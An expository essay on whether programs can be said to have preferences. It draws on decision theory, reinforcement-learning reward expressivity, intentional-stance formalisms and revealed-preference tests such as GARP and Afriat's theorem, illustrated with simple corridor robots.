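# Whether a Program Can Have Preferences

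## What it would mean for a program to have preferences

A preference is a comparative evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "agent A prefers X to Y", where the ranking belongs to the agent and need not match what is objectively better. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people buy, and philosophers use them to analyze rational action. Both groups often apply the concept to things that are not people, saying for example that a chess engine "wants" to keep its queen or that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees. We can ask a person what they prefer, and the answer carries some weight, but for most programs an observer has only the behavior and the code, and it is not obvious how to infer from either what the program prefers.

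### The blue-minimizing robot

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the blogger Scott Alexander described a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot rolls forward, sweeps the camera around and computes the average color of the pixels. If the blue component in part of the scene passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at that part and moves on. Anyone who watched it for an afternoon would conclude that its purpose is to eliminate blue things.

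Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a gray projector casts a blue hologram. Each time the robot enters, it fires through the hologram, to no effect, and never at the projector, although destroying the projector would reduce the amount of blue. Next he puts a color-inverting lens over the robot's camera, and it starts shooting yellow things. It does nothing to prevent the change of lens or correct for it afterwards, because the program contains no instruction about lenses. Adding a side module with human-level intelligence and a full understanding of holograms makes no difference either, because the firing rule stays the same.

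Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Its goal could be redescribed as minimizing whatever registers as blue in its current visual system, except holograms, but he rejects this as overfitting a curve. If the Department of Homeland Security built the robot to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, then the goal was the department's, and the code did not capture it.

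The hologram alone does not establish this, since a person who swings at a hologram in good faith has a goal and a false belief. The evidence against the robot is that correcting the belief changes nothing. In the comments, Wei Dai made the case harder by describing a robot that behaves like Alexander's but chooses actions by their predicted consequences. It models the world as a flat grid of colored cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change color, and gives negative utility to blue cells. But the world is not a grid of cells with intrinsic colors, and Dai asked what this second robot "actually wants". One reader answered that it wants less blue in its grid, so tampering with the camera would serve as well as firing the laser. Another thought it wants whichever action its current model rates best, and that this may not correspond to any coherent utility function over the real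 world. A third replied that the question matters to humans, who have some capacity to reflect on what they want, but certainly not to the robot.

Dai's variant shows that behavior alone cannot settle whether a machine contains a goal, and that finding a goal in the code may leave open what in the world the goal is about.

### Three corridor programs

It is easier to be exact about a smaller machine, such as a robot in a corridor of five squares numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each step the robot can move left, move right or stay, and one of the squares has a battery charger. Program A moves the robot right until it reaches square 5, where it stops. Program B moves the robot to the charger, wherever that is, and stops there. Program C moves the robot to squares 2 and 3, then back and forth between them. The table lists each program's move on squares 1 to 5, in order.

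| Program | Charger on square 5 | Charger on square 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | right, right, right, right, stay | right, right, right, right, stay |
| B | right, right, right, right, stay | right, stay, left, left, left |
| C | right, right, left, left, left | right, right, left, left, left |

While the charger is on square 5, A and B make the same move from every square, so nobody can tell them apart by watching. Once somebody moves the charger to square 2, A goes right from square 4 and B goes left.

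A *policy* is a rule that specifies what a system does in every situation it could face. A's policy is to move right on squares 1 to 4 and stay on square 5, wherever the charger is. A and B therefore have different policies, even though long records of their behavior may be identical.

A *history* is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a moment, whereas a state is how the world is at that moment. A robot on square 3 may have come from square 1 by two moves right or from square 5 by two moves left, so the same state can have different histories. Programs A, B and C respond only to the present state, but a program with a memory could respond to the history.

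A *preference relation* compares options in pairs, in the form "X is at least as preferred as Y". If this holds in only one direction, the preference is strict, and if it holds in both, the agent is indifferent between them. One preference relation for the corridor ranks every square above all the squares to its left.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that more preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Giving square *n* the number *n* does this for the ranking just described. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a function can represent a preference relation only if the relation is complete and transitive. A complete relation compares every pair of options. In a transitive relation, if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z. If only the order matters, many functions can represent the same ranking.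 For example, numbering the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 ranks them in the same order as numbering them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The utility functions *n* and *n*² can lead to different choices when outcomes depend on chance. *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a coin toss puts the robot on square 1 or square 5. With utility *n*, the expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 5 = 3, which equals the utility of square 3 for certain. With utility *n*², it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 25 = 13, compared with 9 for square 3. An agent that maximizes expected utility would be indifferent between the gamble and square 3 with utility *n*, but would take the gamble with utility *n*². Choices under risk can therefore be used to learn about the gaps between utilities as well as their order. They don't determine the unit or the zero point, since 2*n* +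 7 leads to the same choices as *n*.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and an observer may describe a system as maximizing the sum of these numbers over time. Suppose the reward is 1 for each step that ends on square 5 and 0 for every other step. Over ten steps from square 1, program A's rewards total 7 and program C's total 0.

### What a system does, what it is and what it wants

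None of these definitions gives an observer a way to get from a program to a utility function. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, took up that problem in *An algorithm with preferences* (2016), with Alexander's robot in mind. He considers an entity H that follows an algorithm, alH. He defines what H *does* as the actions it takes, and what H *is* as the algorithm itself. To determine what H *wants*, an observer has to interpret its behavior, perhaps with the help of the code, and arrive at a utility function or reward function meant to capture H's preferences. One reader objected that an entity is more than its algorithm and affects its surroundings in ways the algorithm does not cover, as a robot warms the corridor it drives through. Armstrong did not insist on his definitions of doing and being. He was concerned with what H wants, because an observer has to construct an account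 of it.

Researchers can easily hide this construction in how they set up a problem. If they begin with "H is an agent that maximizes *u*", they have already written H as alH(*u*), an algorithm that takes a goal as input. Armstrong's example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine has to work out a person's values. The model represents those values as a parameter θ, which the person knows and acts on according to alH(θ). The person's values are then an objective fact, because the modeler built them into the model.

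Actual programs may have no such slot. Interpretation in Armstrong's sense starts from an algorithm with no variable for a goal and rewrites it as an algorithm applied to a goal:

alH = alH_i(u_i)

The index *i* is there because a program may have several rewritings. Program A can be written as "go to square *u*" with *u* = 5, as "go as far as possible in direction *u*" with *u* = right, or as "get as far as possible from square *u*" with *u* = 1. In a corridor of five squares, all three produce exactly A's moves. But with a sixth square on the right, the first still stops at square 5, while the other two continue to square 6. With ten more squares on the left, the third goes left instead.

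Knowing the form of the algorithm would make the goal much easier to identify. Someone who knows that the robot runs "go to square *u*" can learn the goal by watching it stop once. Armstrong points out that knowing only the combined alH(θ) doesn't help in this way, because it doesn't show which part is the algorithm and which is the goal. The code may still contain clues. If A's code tests for the number 5, that gives some support to the first reading, and if it tests for a wall, that gives some support to the second.

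### A pattern in choices or a cause of choices

Armstrong's "wants" leaves open whether a correct interpretation describes something real inside the system or is only a convenient way to organize its behavior. Economists and philosophers were debating the same question before Armstrong. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviorism as the view that preferences and beliefs are nothing but constructs that redescribe behavior. They define mentalism as the view that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, on a par with electrons, which are also not directly observed.

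On the behaviorist reading, program A prefers square 5 to square 4 if it ends up on 5 when it could have ended up on 4, and the preference consists of nothing more. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to rebuild the theory of consumer choice on this basis, and the approach became known as revealed preference theory. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes a practical use of the approach, in which economists fit a utility function to choices from some sets of options and use it to infer choices from other sets.

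Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind that help cause choices, which are actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences in economics are total evaluations, which take into account every consideration the agent finds relevant.

The most persuasive argument against the behaviorist reading is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In Guala's *Preferences* (2019), Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli and believes that both are open. Both men go to Bella Napoli, so opposite preferences lead to the same choice. The same problem can arise with a program. If a faulty sensor reports that the charger is on square 2 when it is on square 5, program B drives to square 2, and an observer who doesn't know about the sensor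 will conclude that B prefers square 2. Beck also argues that if preferring the vegetarian dish is the same thing as choosing it, the preference cannot causally explain the choice.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes to the argument from belief that beliefs may enter the description of the options, but argues that the preference itself remains a matter of behavior. On this account, Tony believed Vesuvio was not an option, so he did not pass it over. This preserves the definition, but it means that we need to know Tony's beliefs before we can infer his preferences from his choices. Beck also doubts that behaviorism has much advantage to make up for this, since functionalists, who identify a mental state by its causal role, can ignore the details of the mechanism just as well.

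Dietrich and List argue from scientific practice that economists should provisionally take preferences to be real. Scientists ordinarily accept the entities that their best theories posit, and the best theories of economic decisions posit preferences. To show what is at stake, Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but when offered only the medium and the small, takes the small one. No ranking of the apples produces both choices. The guest may be following a norm of politeness, seeking approval, or ranking each apple together with the others on offer. All three explanations fit these choices, but they can imply different choices in a situation nobody has observed.

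The argument applies only partly to programs. It justifies belief in preferences where the best theory of a system needs them, and the best theory of program A is a line or two of code. Some mentalists would not apply the argument to programs at all. They reserve preferences for humans and perhaps higher animals, and think an observer can merely interpret the behavior of machines, plants and institutions as choice. Guala takes a position between the camps that allows more kinds of systems to have preferences. He sees preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and that very different mechanisms can produce. Laboratory mice that have to work for different kinds of water follow a well-defined demand curve. Hermit crabs under electric shock give up a poor shell more readily than a good one. A hiring committee can have circular preferences because of its voting rules, even if no member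 has a psychological quirk. In all these cases, behavior shifts systematically as costs and benefits change, and the theory excludes habits that are wholly insensitive to cost. Alexander's robot does badly by that standard because its program doesn't include any cost of firing.

The phrase "utility function" is ambiguous in the same way in writing on AI design. *Autonomy, utility, and desire; against consequentialism in AI design* distinguishes three kinds of goals. An agent's desires are the goals it represents internally. Its empirical goals are those an observer infers from its actions over a long period, and its reflective goals are those it would settle on after revising its own goals. According to the essay, desires and empirical goals can differ because a utility function may be too complex for an agent to store or compute, yet the agent could still act as if it had that function without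 representing it anywhere.

### Three requirements for a useful criterion

One can judge a procedure for attributing preferences without settling what preferences are. A useful procedure should rule out preferences in some systems, identify one utility function or a narrow family of them, and predict choices in new situations.

If every system meets the criterion for having preferences, we learn nothing about a program by saying that it has them. This is a real risk because any behavior maximizes some utility function, including C's shuttling between squares 2 and 3. A criterion could avoid the problem without a sharp line if it were a matter of degree, with A scoring higher than C.

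Requiring a single utility function would be too strict, because *n* and 2*n* + 7 lead to the same choices even under risk. A family that contains only such variants is harmless, but one that contains both "reach square 5" and "get away from square 1" is a problem, because people usually want to know which of the two is correct. An engineer who wanted to serve A's goal in a longer corridor, for example, would have to send the robot to different places depending on the answer.

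Prediction matters because a description that only has to fit past behavior can always be revised after the next surprise. "Wants square 5" and "wants the charger" fit program B equally well until the charger moves, and then one of them fails. Alexander's repaired description of his robot, with its exception for holograms, fits everything so far but doesn't help predict how the robot will respond to the next odd object. Successful prediction is not enough, though, because every move program C will ever make can be predicted from its source code, without any mention of a preference. The goal itself has to improve the prediction, so someone who knows the goal and the layout of an unfamiliar corridor should predict the robot's moves better than someone who knows only the layout.

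## Why any behavior maximizes some utility function

The proof that any behavior maximizes some utility function takes two lines and requires no knowledge of how the program works. It works because the observer may assign utility to anything. Describing a program as maximizing utility is informative only if the observer limits what utility may depend on.

### A utility function made from the policy

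Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, set out the construction during a dispute about whether highly capable AI systems must pursue goals. Take any policy that picks one action after each history. For a history h and an action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

U is at most 1 on each step, so no policy can total more than T over a run of T steps. The original policy gets 1 on every step and totals T, so it maximizes U.

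A policy that departs from the original after some history it reaches loses a point there and totals less than T. The original is therefore the unique maximizer, apart from policies that differ from it only in situations that never arise. The proof assumes that the robot cannot change the length of the run. If it could press a button to get more time, it might give up one point now for many points later. Setting U to 0 on every step after the first departure prevents this.

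For program A, U assigns 1 to moving right from squares 1 to 4 and to staying on square 5. Over ten steps from square 1, A totals 10, while program C totals 6 because it makes A's move only on squares 1 and 2. If we construct a function for C in the same way, C totals 10 and A totals 2, so each program perfectly maximizes its own function.

Shah's examples include an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A" and a robot that constantly twitches. The robot's U assigns 1 to twitching after every history. If the robot wanted to twitch, we would expect it to protect its power supply so that it could keep twitching, but a motor wired to a random number generator doesn't do that. If the motor burns out, the observer can change U to assign 1 to lying still from then on, and the robot maximizes U perfectly again.

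Fitting a utility function to any behavior is easy, even though economists derive utility functions from demanding axioms. Most of those axioms concern gambles, and Shah points out that if the world contains no chance, transitivity is almost the only requirement left. An observer who sees only which history a program brings about can rank that history above all the others, and this ranking is automatically transitive.

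### Describing outcomes finely enough

Philosophers had encountered the same problem in the theory of rational choice. John Broome explains in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that Humeans believe no preference is irrational by itself. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) retells Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could go mountaineering. If we count staying home as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not, his preferences no longer form a cycle. He ranks staying home without cowardice highest, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying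 home as a coward.

But this works for any cycle, so transitivity no longer rules anything out. We can always treat "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as different outcomes and rank one at the top and the other at the bottom. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns. Because of odd feelings about each pairing, Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Redescribing the outcomes makes Herb as consistent as Maurice.

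Maurice's behavior can't reveal the inconsistency either. On the new description, transitivity requires him to prefer staying home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying home when he could go mountaineering is the cowardly version. Broome calls a preference "practical" if the person could actually choose between the two options. He concluded that a moderate Humean has to accept any pattern of practical preferences, as Mamou (2018) recounts in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*.

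James Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, also holds that behavior cannot reveal intransitive preferences. If someone chooses X over Y, later Y over Z, and later still Z over X, the Y in the first choice is not quite the Y in the second. The two were available at different times, and the person may care about that or about some other difference between the occasions. Adrian Piper similarly notes, in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, that when an action seems self-defeating, an observer can always find an unconscious desire that it satisfies.

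Broome's remedy is to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might qualify, while Herb's feelings about pairings presumably would not. But Filipović asks about a Maurice who would feel silly if he refused to go mountaineering and then watched a documentary about mountains at home. To decide whether silliness counts, we already need to know what it is rational to care about. That is awkward for a Humean, and more so for anyone studying a program, since there is no accepted theory of what a shuttling robot ought to care about.

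Dreier keeps the fine descriptions but also applies transitivity to hypothetical preferences. Maurice has to imagine staying home without the cowardice and say whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. This requires an agent that can answer questions about choices it will never face. Filipović objects that Herb could supply suitable answers too. Mamou objects that some reasonable people would fail the test. Mauricette, for example, makes the same three choices as Maurice, but she does so because Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed home. In her case, Rome has to be split into two options, one where she could have stayed home and one where she couldn't, and she may never prefer staying home to mountaineering, even hypothetically.

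Mamou proposes that a description should include everything relevant to the agent from the start, so that nothing is left to redescribe later. We would then need a separate theory to determine which descriptions are acceptable. Filipović points out that if the agent's own interests decide this, Herb's feelings count as relevant and his cycle is acceptable again. Filipović would rather keep the coarse outcomes and give up the idea that transitivity is required in every domain. We could then require transitivity of Herb but not of Maurice, though we would lose a universal test of rationality.

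### Utility that depends only on the present square

A utility function over histories describes outcomes in extreme detail, counting each of the robot's arrivals at square 3 as a different outcome. At the other extreme, an observer may assign rewards only to squares.

Let V(s) be the largest total reward the robot can still collect from square s, with later steps counting slightly less so that the total stays finite. On square 2, program C moves right although it could stay. Moving right is the only best move only if V(3) is greater than V(2). On square 3, C moves left although it could stay, so V(2) must also be greater than V(3). These conditions contradict each other, so no assignment of rewards to squares makes C the only best policy.

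C can still tie for best. If squares 2 and 3 are worth 1 and the others 0, C collects as much as possible, but so do programs that stop on square 2 or square 3. The reward explains why C stays on those squares, but not why it keeps moving. Similarly, if twitching doesn't change the robot's surroundings, a reward on states cannot favor twitching over lying still.

This restriction gives the idea of a goal some content, because it makes program A, for which a reward on square 5 is enough, different in kind from C. However, the result depends on what the observer includes in the state. If the state also records the previous square, and the reward is 1 for being on 3 after 2 or on 2 after 3, then C is the unique best policy.

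Preferences can also reasonably depend on the past. Someone who wants to keep a promise cares about something that a snapshot of the present may not record. Shah therefore sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function, if it has one, would be defined over snapshots.

### Which goals a step-by-step reward can express

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers usually let the reward depend on both the current state and the action, and they call it *Markov* if it doesn't depend on anything earlier.

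Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, characterize which sets of policies can be exactly the optimal ones for a reward of this kind. The set must consist of all the policies that keep to some list of permitted actions for each state. A reward that assigns 0 to permitted actions and −1 to all others makes exactly those policies optimal. If the lists contain only C's moves, C is the only optimal policy. When rewards can depend on actions, every deterministic policy without memory therefore has a reward that makes it the only optimal policy, so A and C no longer differ in this respect.

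Some goals still have no such reward. One is "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both optimal, then both moves are optimal in every state, so a policy that goes left in some states and right in others is optimal too. Another is playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because any reward that makes this optimal also makes it optimal to always play rock.

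In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied goals that involve more than a best policy. In a grid with a goal square and a fire, for example, we can know the fastest route to the goal without knowing whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. They considered three types of goal: sets of acceptable policies, orderings of policies, and orderings of sequences of states and actions. For each type, they proved that some goals have no Markov reward that expresses them. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does.

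Two kinds of goal cause the failures. In the first, a designer wants a robot to take different actions in two rooms and doesn't mind which action goes with which room. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, both actions are optimal in both rooms, so a policy that repeats the same action is also optimal. The second kind of goal depends on what the robot would do in places it never visits. Starting from square 1, program C never reaches square 4, so no reward can give C a higher total from that start than a program that differs from C only on square 4.

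In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which a goal amounts to maximizing a sum of rewards. They started with preferences over histories and over gambles between histories, and used the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportions doesn't change their order. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

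Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they fit the expected value of some utility function u over histories. A reward function that may depend on history then comes for free. The reward for step t after history h is

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

The sum of these differences is the utility of the whole history, but calculating the reward may require a complete memory of everything that has happened.

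A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. In its simplest version, when two histories are equally likely and an extra step must be added to the start of one, the agent doesn't care which one gets it. The value of a step therefore cannot depend on what comes after it. In the general version, a step can also reduce the importance of everything after it by some factor. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences fit a Markov reward with such discounting exactly when they satisfy all five axioms.

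The goal with two rooms violates the fifth axiom because the right action in one room depends on what the robot does in the other. An aversion to variance can also violate it. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 points by chance and may then add 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance strongly enough, it will add 1 after receiving 0 and add 0 after receiving 1, so its total is always 1. The agent has to remember the first result to do this, and no Markov reward makes that behavior optimal unless the state records the result.

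These theorems limit which goals someone can express with a reward. They don't help an observer tell from a program's behavior alone whether it has a goal, because behavior shows which policy the program follows, not how it would rank the alternatives.

### Attributing beliefs and a goal together

So far, the observer has taken the robot's surroundings as given. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) drops that assumption and lets the observer attribute beliefs and a goal together. It does this with a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step, the teleo-environment also produces a success or failure signal that the system cannot observe. The attributed goal is to maximize the probability of at least one success.

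The teleo-environment represents what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings, which may be nothing like the real ones. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to the system if no other policy is more likely to succeed in it than the system's own. For example, an observer could describe program A as wanting to reach square 5, or as wanting the charger and believing that it is always on square 5, whatever the sensors report. On the second description, A wants the same thing as B but is mistaken about where it is. If A might also plan badly, the observer could describe it in even more ways.

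Every system has at least one such interpretation, because in a teleo-environment where success never occurs, all policies do equally well and so every policy is optimal. This interpretation is useless because it fits every system, so McGregor and colleagues ask when a teleo-environment *specifies* a policy, meaning that no other policy does as well in it. They prove that all deterministic policies, and only deterministic policies, can be specified in this way.

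Program A is the only policy that maximizes the chance of success if a coin toss decides success on each step as long as the robot has made only A's moves, and success is impossible after any other move. A robot that follows A forever is certain to succeed eventually, while one that departs from A on the third step has had only two tosses and succeeds with probability ¾. We can construct a similar task for C or for a twitching robot. A random policy can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies. If tossing a coin between left and right is optimal, always going left must be optimal too.

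The result changes if the observer considers only policies that the system could carry out with limited memory. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver, a problem from game theory. In a simple form, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember having passed the first. Always exiting fails, and so does never exiting. The unique best policy without memory is to exit at random with probability ½ each time, which succeeds with probability ½ × ½ = ¼.

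An attribution should also make sense from one step to the next. McGregor and colleagues show that if a teleo-environment fits a policy now, an updated version will fit the rest of the policy after the next step. They call this update *value-laden filtering*. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, and takes account of the new sensor reading. Unusually, the update also assumes that success has not yet occurred, even though it may have.

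The reason is that only one success counts. Suppose that with probability 0.9 an agent succeeds on the first step and enters environment X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y, where it needs action B to succeed. Each action is certain to work in its own environment, but the agent cannot tell X from Y. Ordinary updating favors A because X is more likely. However, A leaves the probability of at least one success at 0.9, while B raises it to 1. The agent therefore does best by acting as if it were in Y. An observer who prefers ordinary updating can get the same policy by redefining the teleo-environment so that success occurs at most once.

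McGregor and colleagues call the specification theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" because it undermines the hope of recognizing agents by some special feature of their behavior. Their framework determines which attributions are consistent with a policy but doesn't rank them. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by saying the agent believes it must do exactly what it does or fail.

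### From fitting a utility function to having preferences

Shah concludes that we cannot infer goals from the fact that a utility function fits. It doesn't help to define a system's preferences as what it would choose between two histories if it had plenty of time to think, since it is unclear how to apply this to an AI system without also applying it to a thermostat or a rock. We also can't use the constructed utility function U to predict behavior, because we have to know what the program will do in a new corridor before we can write down U for that corridor.

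The reverse inference, from an explicit utility function to goals, is more plausible. Shah expects a system that explicitly represents a utility function and maximizes its expected value to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that fits inside a program has to be fairly simple.

Critics reply that the argument makes expected utility look emptier than it is, because it relies on a trivial choice of outcomes. A biologist studying how a bacterium searches for food would count the food it finds and the energy it uses, not treat each movement as valuable in itself. By that measure, a bacterium that wasted energy swimming in circles would fail to maximize utility. The critics add that we can often find out what a system would do in situations that haven't arisen, so we can test a proposed utility function in many more cases.

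The reply works if the observer both restricts what counts as an outcome and has more data. More data alone cannot refute Shah's U, because U already fits the complete policy. Restricting the outcomes is not enough if the record is short, because an observer who sees C step once from square 2 to square 3 can still believe that C wants square 3. But if only squares count as outcomes and the observer knows C's whole policy, no utility function makes that policy the only optimal one.

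The observer still has to justify the list of outcomes, which was Broome's problem. It is less serious here, because an observer predicting a program can treat the list as a hypothesis and drop it if the predictions fail, whereas a theorist of rationality has to say which distinctions an agent may care about. But the observer has to choose the list before looking at the behavior, because adding "having just come from square 2" after watching C turn around can make C a maximizer again.

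## What consistent choices reveal about preferences

Economists who test whether consumers choose consistently decide what counts as an outcome before they look at the data. They define an outcome as a bundle of goods, described only by the quantity of each good, and assume that more is better. Under these restrictions, some purchase records fit no utility function, so a buyer, whether a person or a program, can fail the test.

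### From Samuelson to Afriat and Varian

The data are a list of purchases, with the prices and the buyer's chosen bundle for each. A buyer who takes bundle x when bundle y costs no more reveals a preference for x over y. Samuelson's weak axiom of 1938 rules out revealing the opposite preference on another occasion. In 1950 Houthakker extended the axiom to rule out longer cycles, such as x over y, y over z, and z over x. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, point out that both economists assumed an observer who knows the buyer's entire demand function, meaning what the buyer would choose at any prices and income. In 1967 Sydney Afriat found the right condition for a finite list of purchases. Hal Varian named it the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) in 1982 and gave a fast algorithm for checking it.

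If a buyer chooses bundle x over a bundle y that costs exactly as much, the buyer may be indifferent between them. If y costs less, the buyer could have bought y and some more of everything, so they must strictly prefer x. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids any chain of revealed preferences that leads from a bundle back to itself and includes at least one strict preference.

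Afriat's theorem states that a list of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) exactly when some utility function that increases with every good makes each purchase the best the buyer could afford. Without the assumption that more is better, every list would fit some utility function, because a function that gives every bundle the same utility fits any purchases (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

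It is easy to see why a maximizer satisfies GARP. Along a forbidden chain, utility could never rise and would have to fall at least once, yet the chain ends at the bundle where it began. For the other direction, Afriat showed how to build the function. Write p_t for the prices at purchase t, x_t for the bundle, and p_t · x for what bundle x would have cost at those prices. If the purchases satisfy GARP, there are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

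u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t (p_t · x_s − p_t · x_t).

Here u_t is the utility of the bundle, and λ_t is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the buyer at the time. Linear programming, a standard computer method, finds these numbers. The utility of any other bundle x is then the smallest value of u_t + λ_t (p_t · x − p_t · x_t) over all the purchases.

### One buyer who fails and one who passes

Suppose there are two goods. When the first costs 2 per unit and the second costs 1, a buyer picks 4 units of the first and 2 of the second. When the prices are swapped, the same buyer picks 2 units of the first and 4 of the second.

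| Prices | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 8 | (4, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 8 | 10 | (2, 4) |

Each time, the buyer paid 10 for one bundle and turned down another that cost 8. The first purchase requires (4, 2) to have more utility than (2, 4), and the second requires the reverse, so no increasing utility function fits both.

A second buyer faces the same prices and picks (3, 4) and then (4, 3). Each bundle costs 10 when chosen, and the other would have cost 11. Neither purchase reveals anything about the bundle that was out of reach, so there is no conflict. Afriat's inequalities hold with both u's equal to 0 and both λ's equal to 1. For a units of the first good and b of the second, this gives the utility function

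U(a, b) = min(2a + b, a + 2b) − 10.

At prices (2, 1), a bundle (a, b) costs 2a + b. With 10 to spend, the buyer cannot get U above 0, and (3, 4) reaches exactly 0. The same holds for (4, 3) at the other prices.

U gives the two bundles equal utility, but the purchases don't require this. Afriat's inequalities still hold if the utility of (4, 3) rises to 1, and the resulting function ranks (4, 3) above (3, 4). Another function that fits ranks them the other way round. Many utility functions therefore fit the purchases, and an observer who has seen both cannot predict which of the two bundles the buyer would take if both were affordable. The observer can tell, however, that the buyer prefers (3, 4) to (2, 5), which would have cost only 9.

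### How serious a conflict is

A record of choices either passes GARP or fails it, and a single slip in a long record is enough to fail. Afriat therefore proposed a measure of how far choices are from consistency, now known as the critical cost efficiency index. For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase of x counts as evidence that x is preferred to y only if y cost at most e times as much as x. Lowering e discards comparisons, starting with those where y cost nearly as much as x, until no forbidden chain is left. The index is the highest e that leaves no forbidden chain, or the limit of such values if there is no highest one.

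For the first buyer, the rejected bundle cost 8 and the chosen one 10. If e is above 0.8, then 8 is less than 10e, so both comparisons are still strict and the conflict remains. At e = 0.8, 10e is exactly 8, so both comparisons become weak. The buyer may then be indifferent, which removes the conflict, so the index is 0.8.

An index of 0.8 means that some increasing utility function ranks every purchase at least as high as any bundle that cost up to 80 percent as much. Here min(2a + b, a + 2b) is such a function. At prices (2, 1), the purchase (4, 2) costs 10 and has a utility of 8, and no bundle that costs 8 or less has a utility above 8.

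Many economists instead take an index of 0.8 to mean that the buyer wastes 20 percent of their income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that income is wasted only if the buyer could have obtained the same thing for less. That thing can't be utility, since no utility function fits the choices, but it might be the bundles themselves. The buyer above could have spent 16 instead of 20 by buying each bundle when they had bought the other, a saving of 20 percent. But Echenique gives another pair of purchases with an index of 0.8 where swapping saves 35 percent.

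The index also doesn't measure how often a buyer is inconsistent. Echenique imagines two buyers, Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of tastes. Under one set, they spend nine tenths of their budget on the first good, and under the other, they spend nine tenths on the second. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between them. At the prices Echenique chooses, both have an index of 0.8. A program that malfunctions once in ten runs could likewise score the same as one that switches goals every run.

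### How easily random choices pass

A single purchase always satisfies GARP, even if it is foolish. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a buyer spends 2 on a claim that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads, when the same 2 could have bought a claim that pays 2 if it lands tails. This choice satisfies GARP because money after heads and money after tails count as two different goods.

Two purchases are not a much stricter test. Suppose a program spends 10 at each of the two price pairs above and picks a random point on the budget line. It violates GARP only if it buys more than 3⅓ units of whichever good costs 2, both times. It can afford at most 5 units of that good, so the probability is ⅓ each time, and the program violates GARP one time in nine.

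*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) made the probability that random choices violate GARP the standard measure of a test's power. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) applied this measure to the budgets from two laboratory experiments. Random choices violated GARP in 75 percent of simulated samples for one experiment and 91 percent for the other, which had more budgets. If no two budget lines cross, the probability is zero, because no choices can conflict. Annual household data can come close to this when incomes grow and relative prices barely change.

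Allowing small violations makes the test even easier to pass. In the same simulations, 41 percent of random choosers had an efficiency index of at least 0.95 on the first set of budgets, and 20 percent did on the second. Their average index was 0.88 on the first set and 0.82 on the second. We can therefore learn little from an index until we know how random choosers would score on the same budgets. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, build this comparison into the test by assuming that the consumer chooses randomly unless the data show otherwise.

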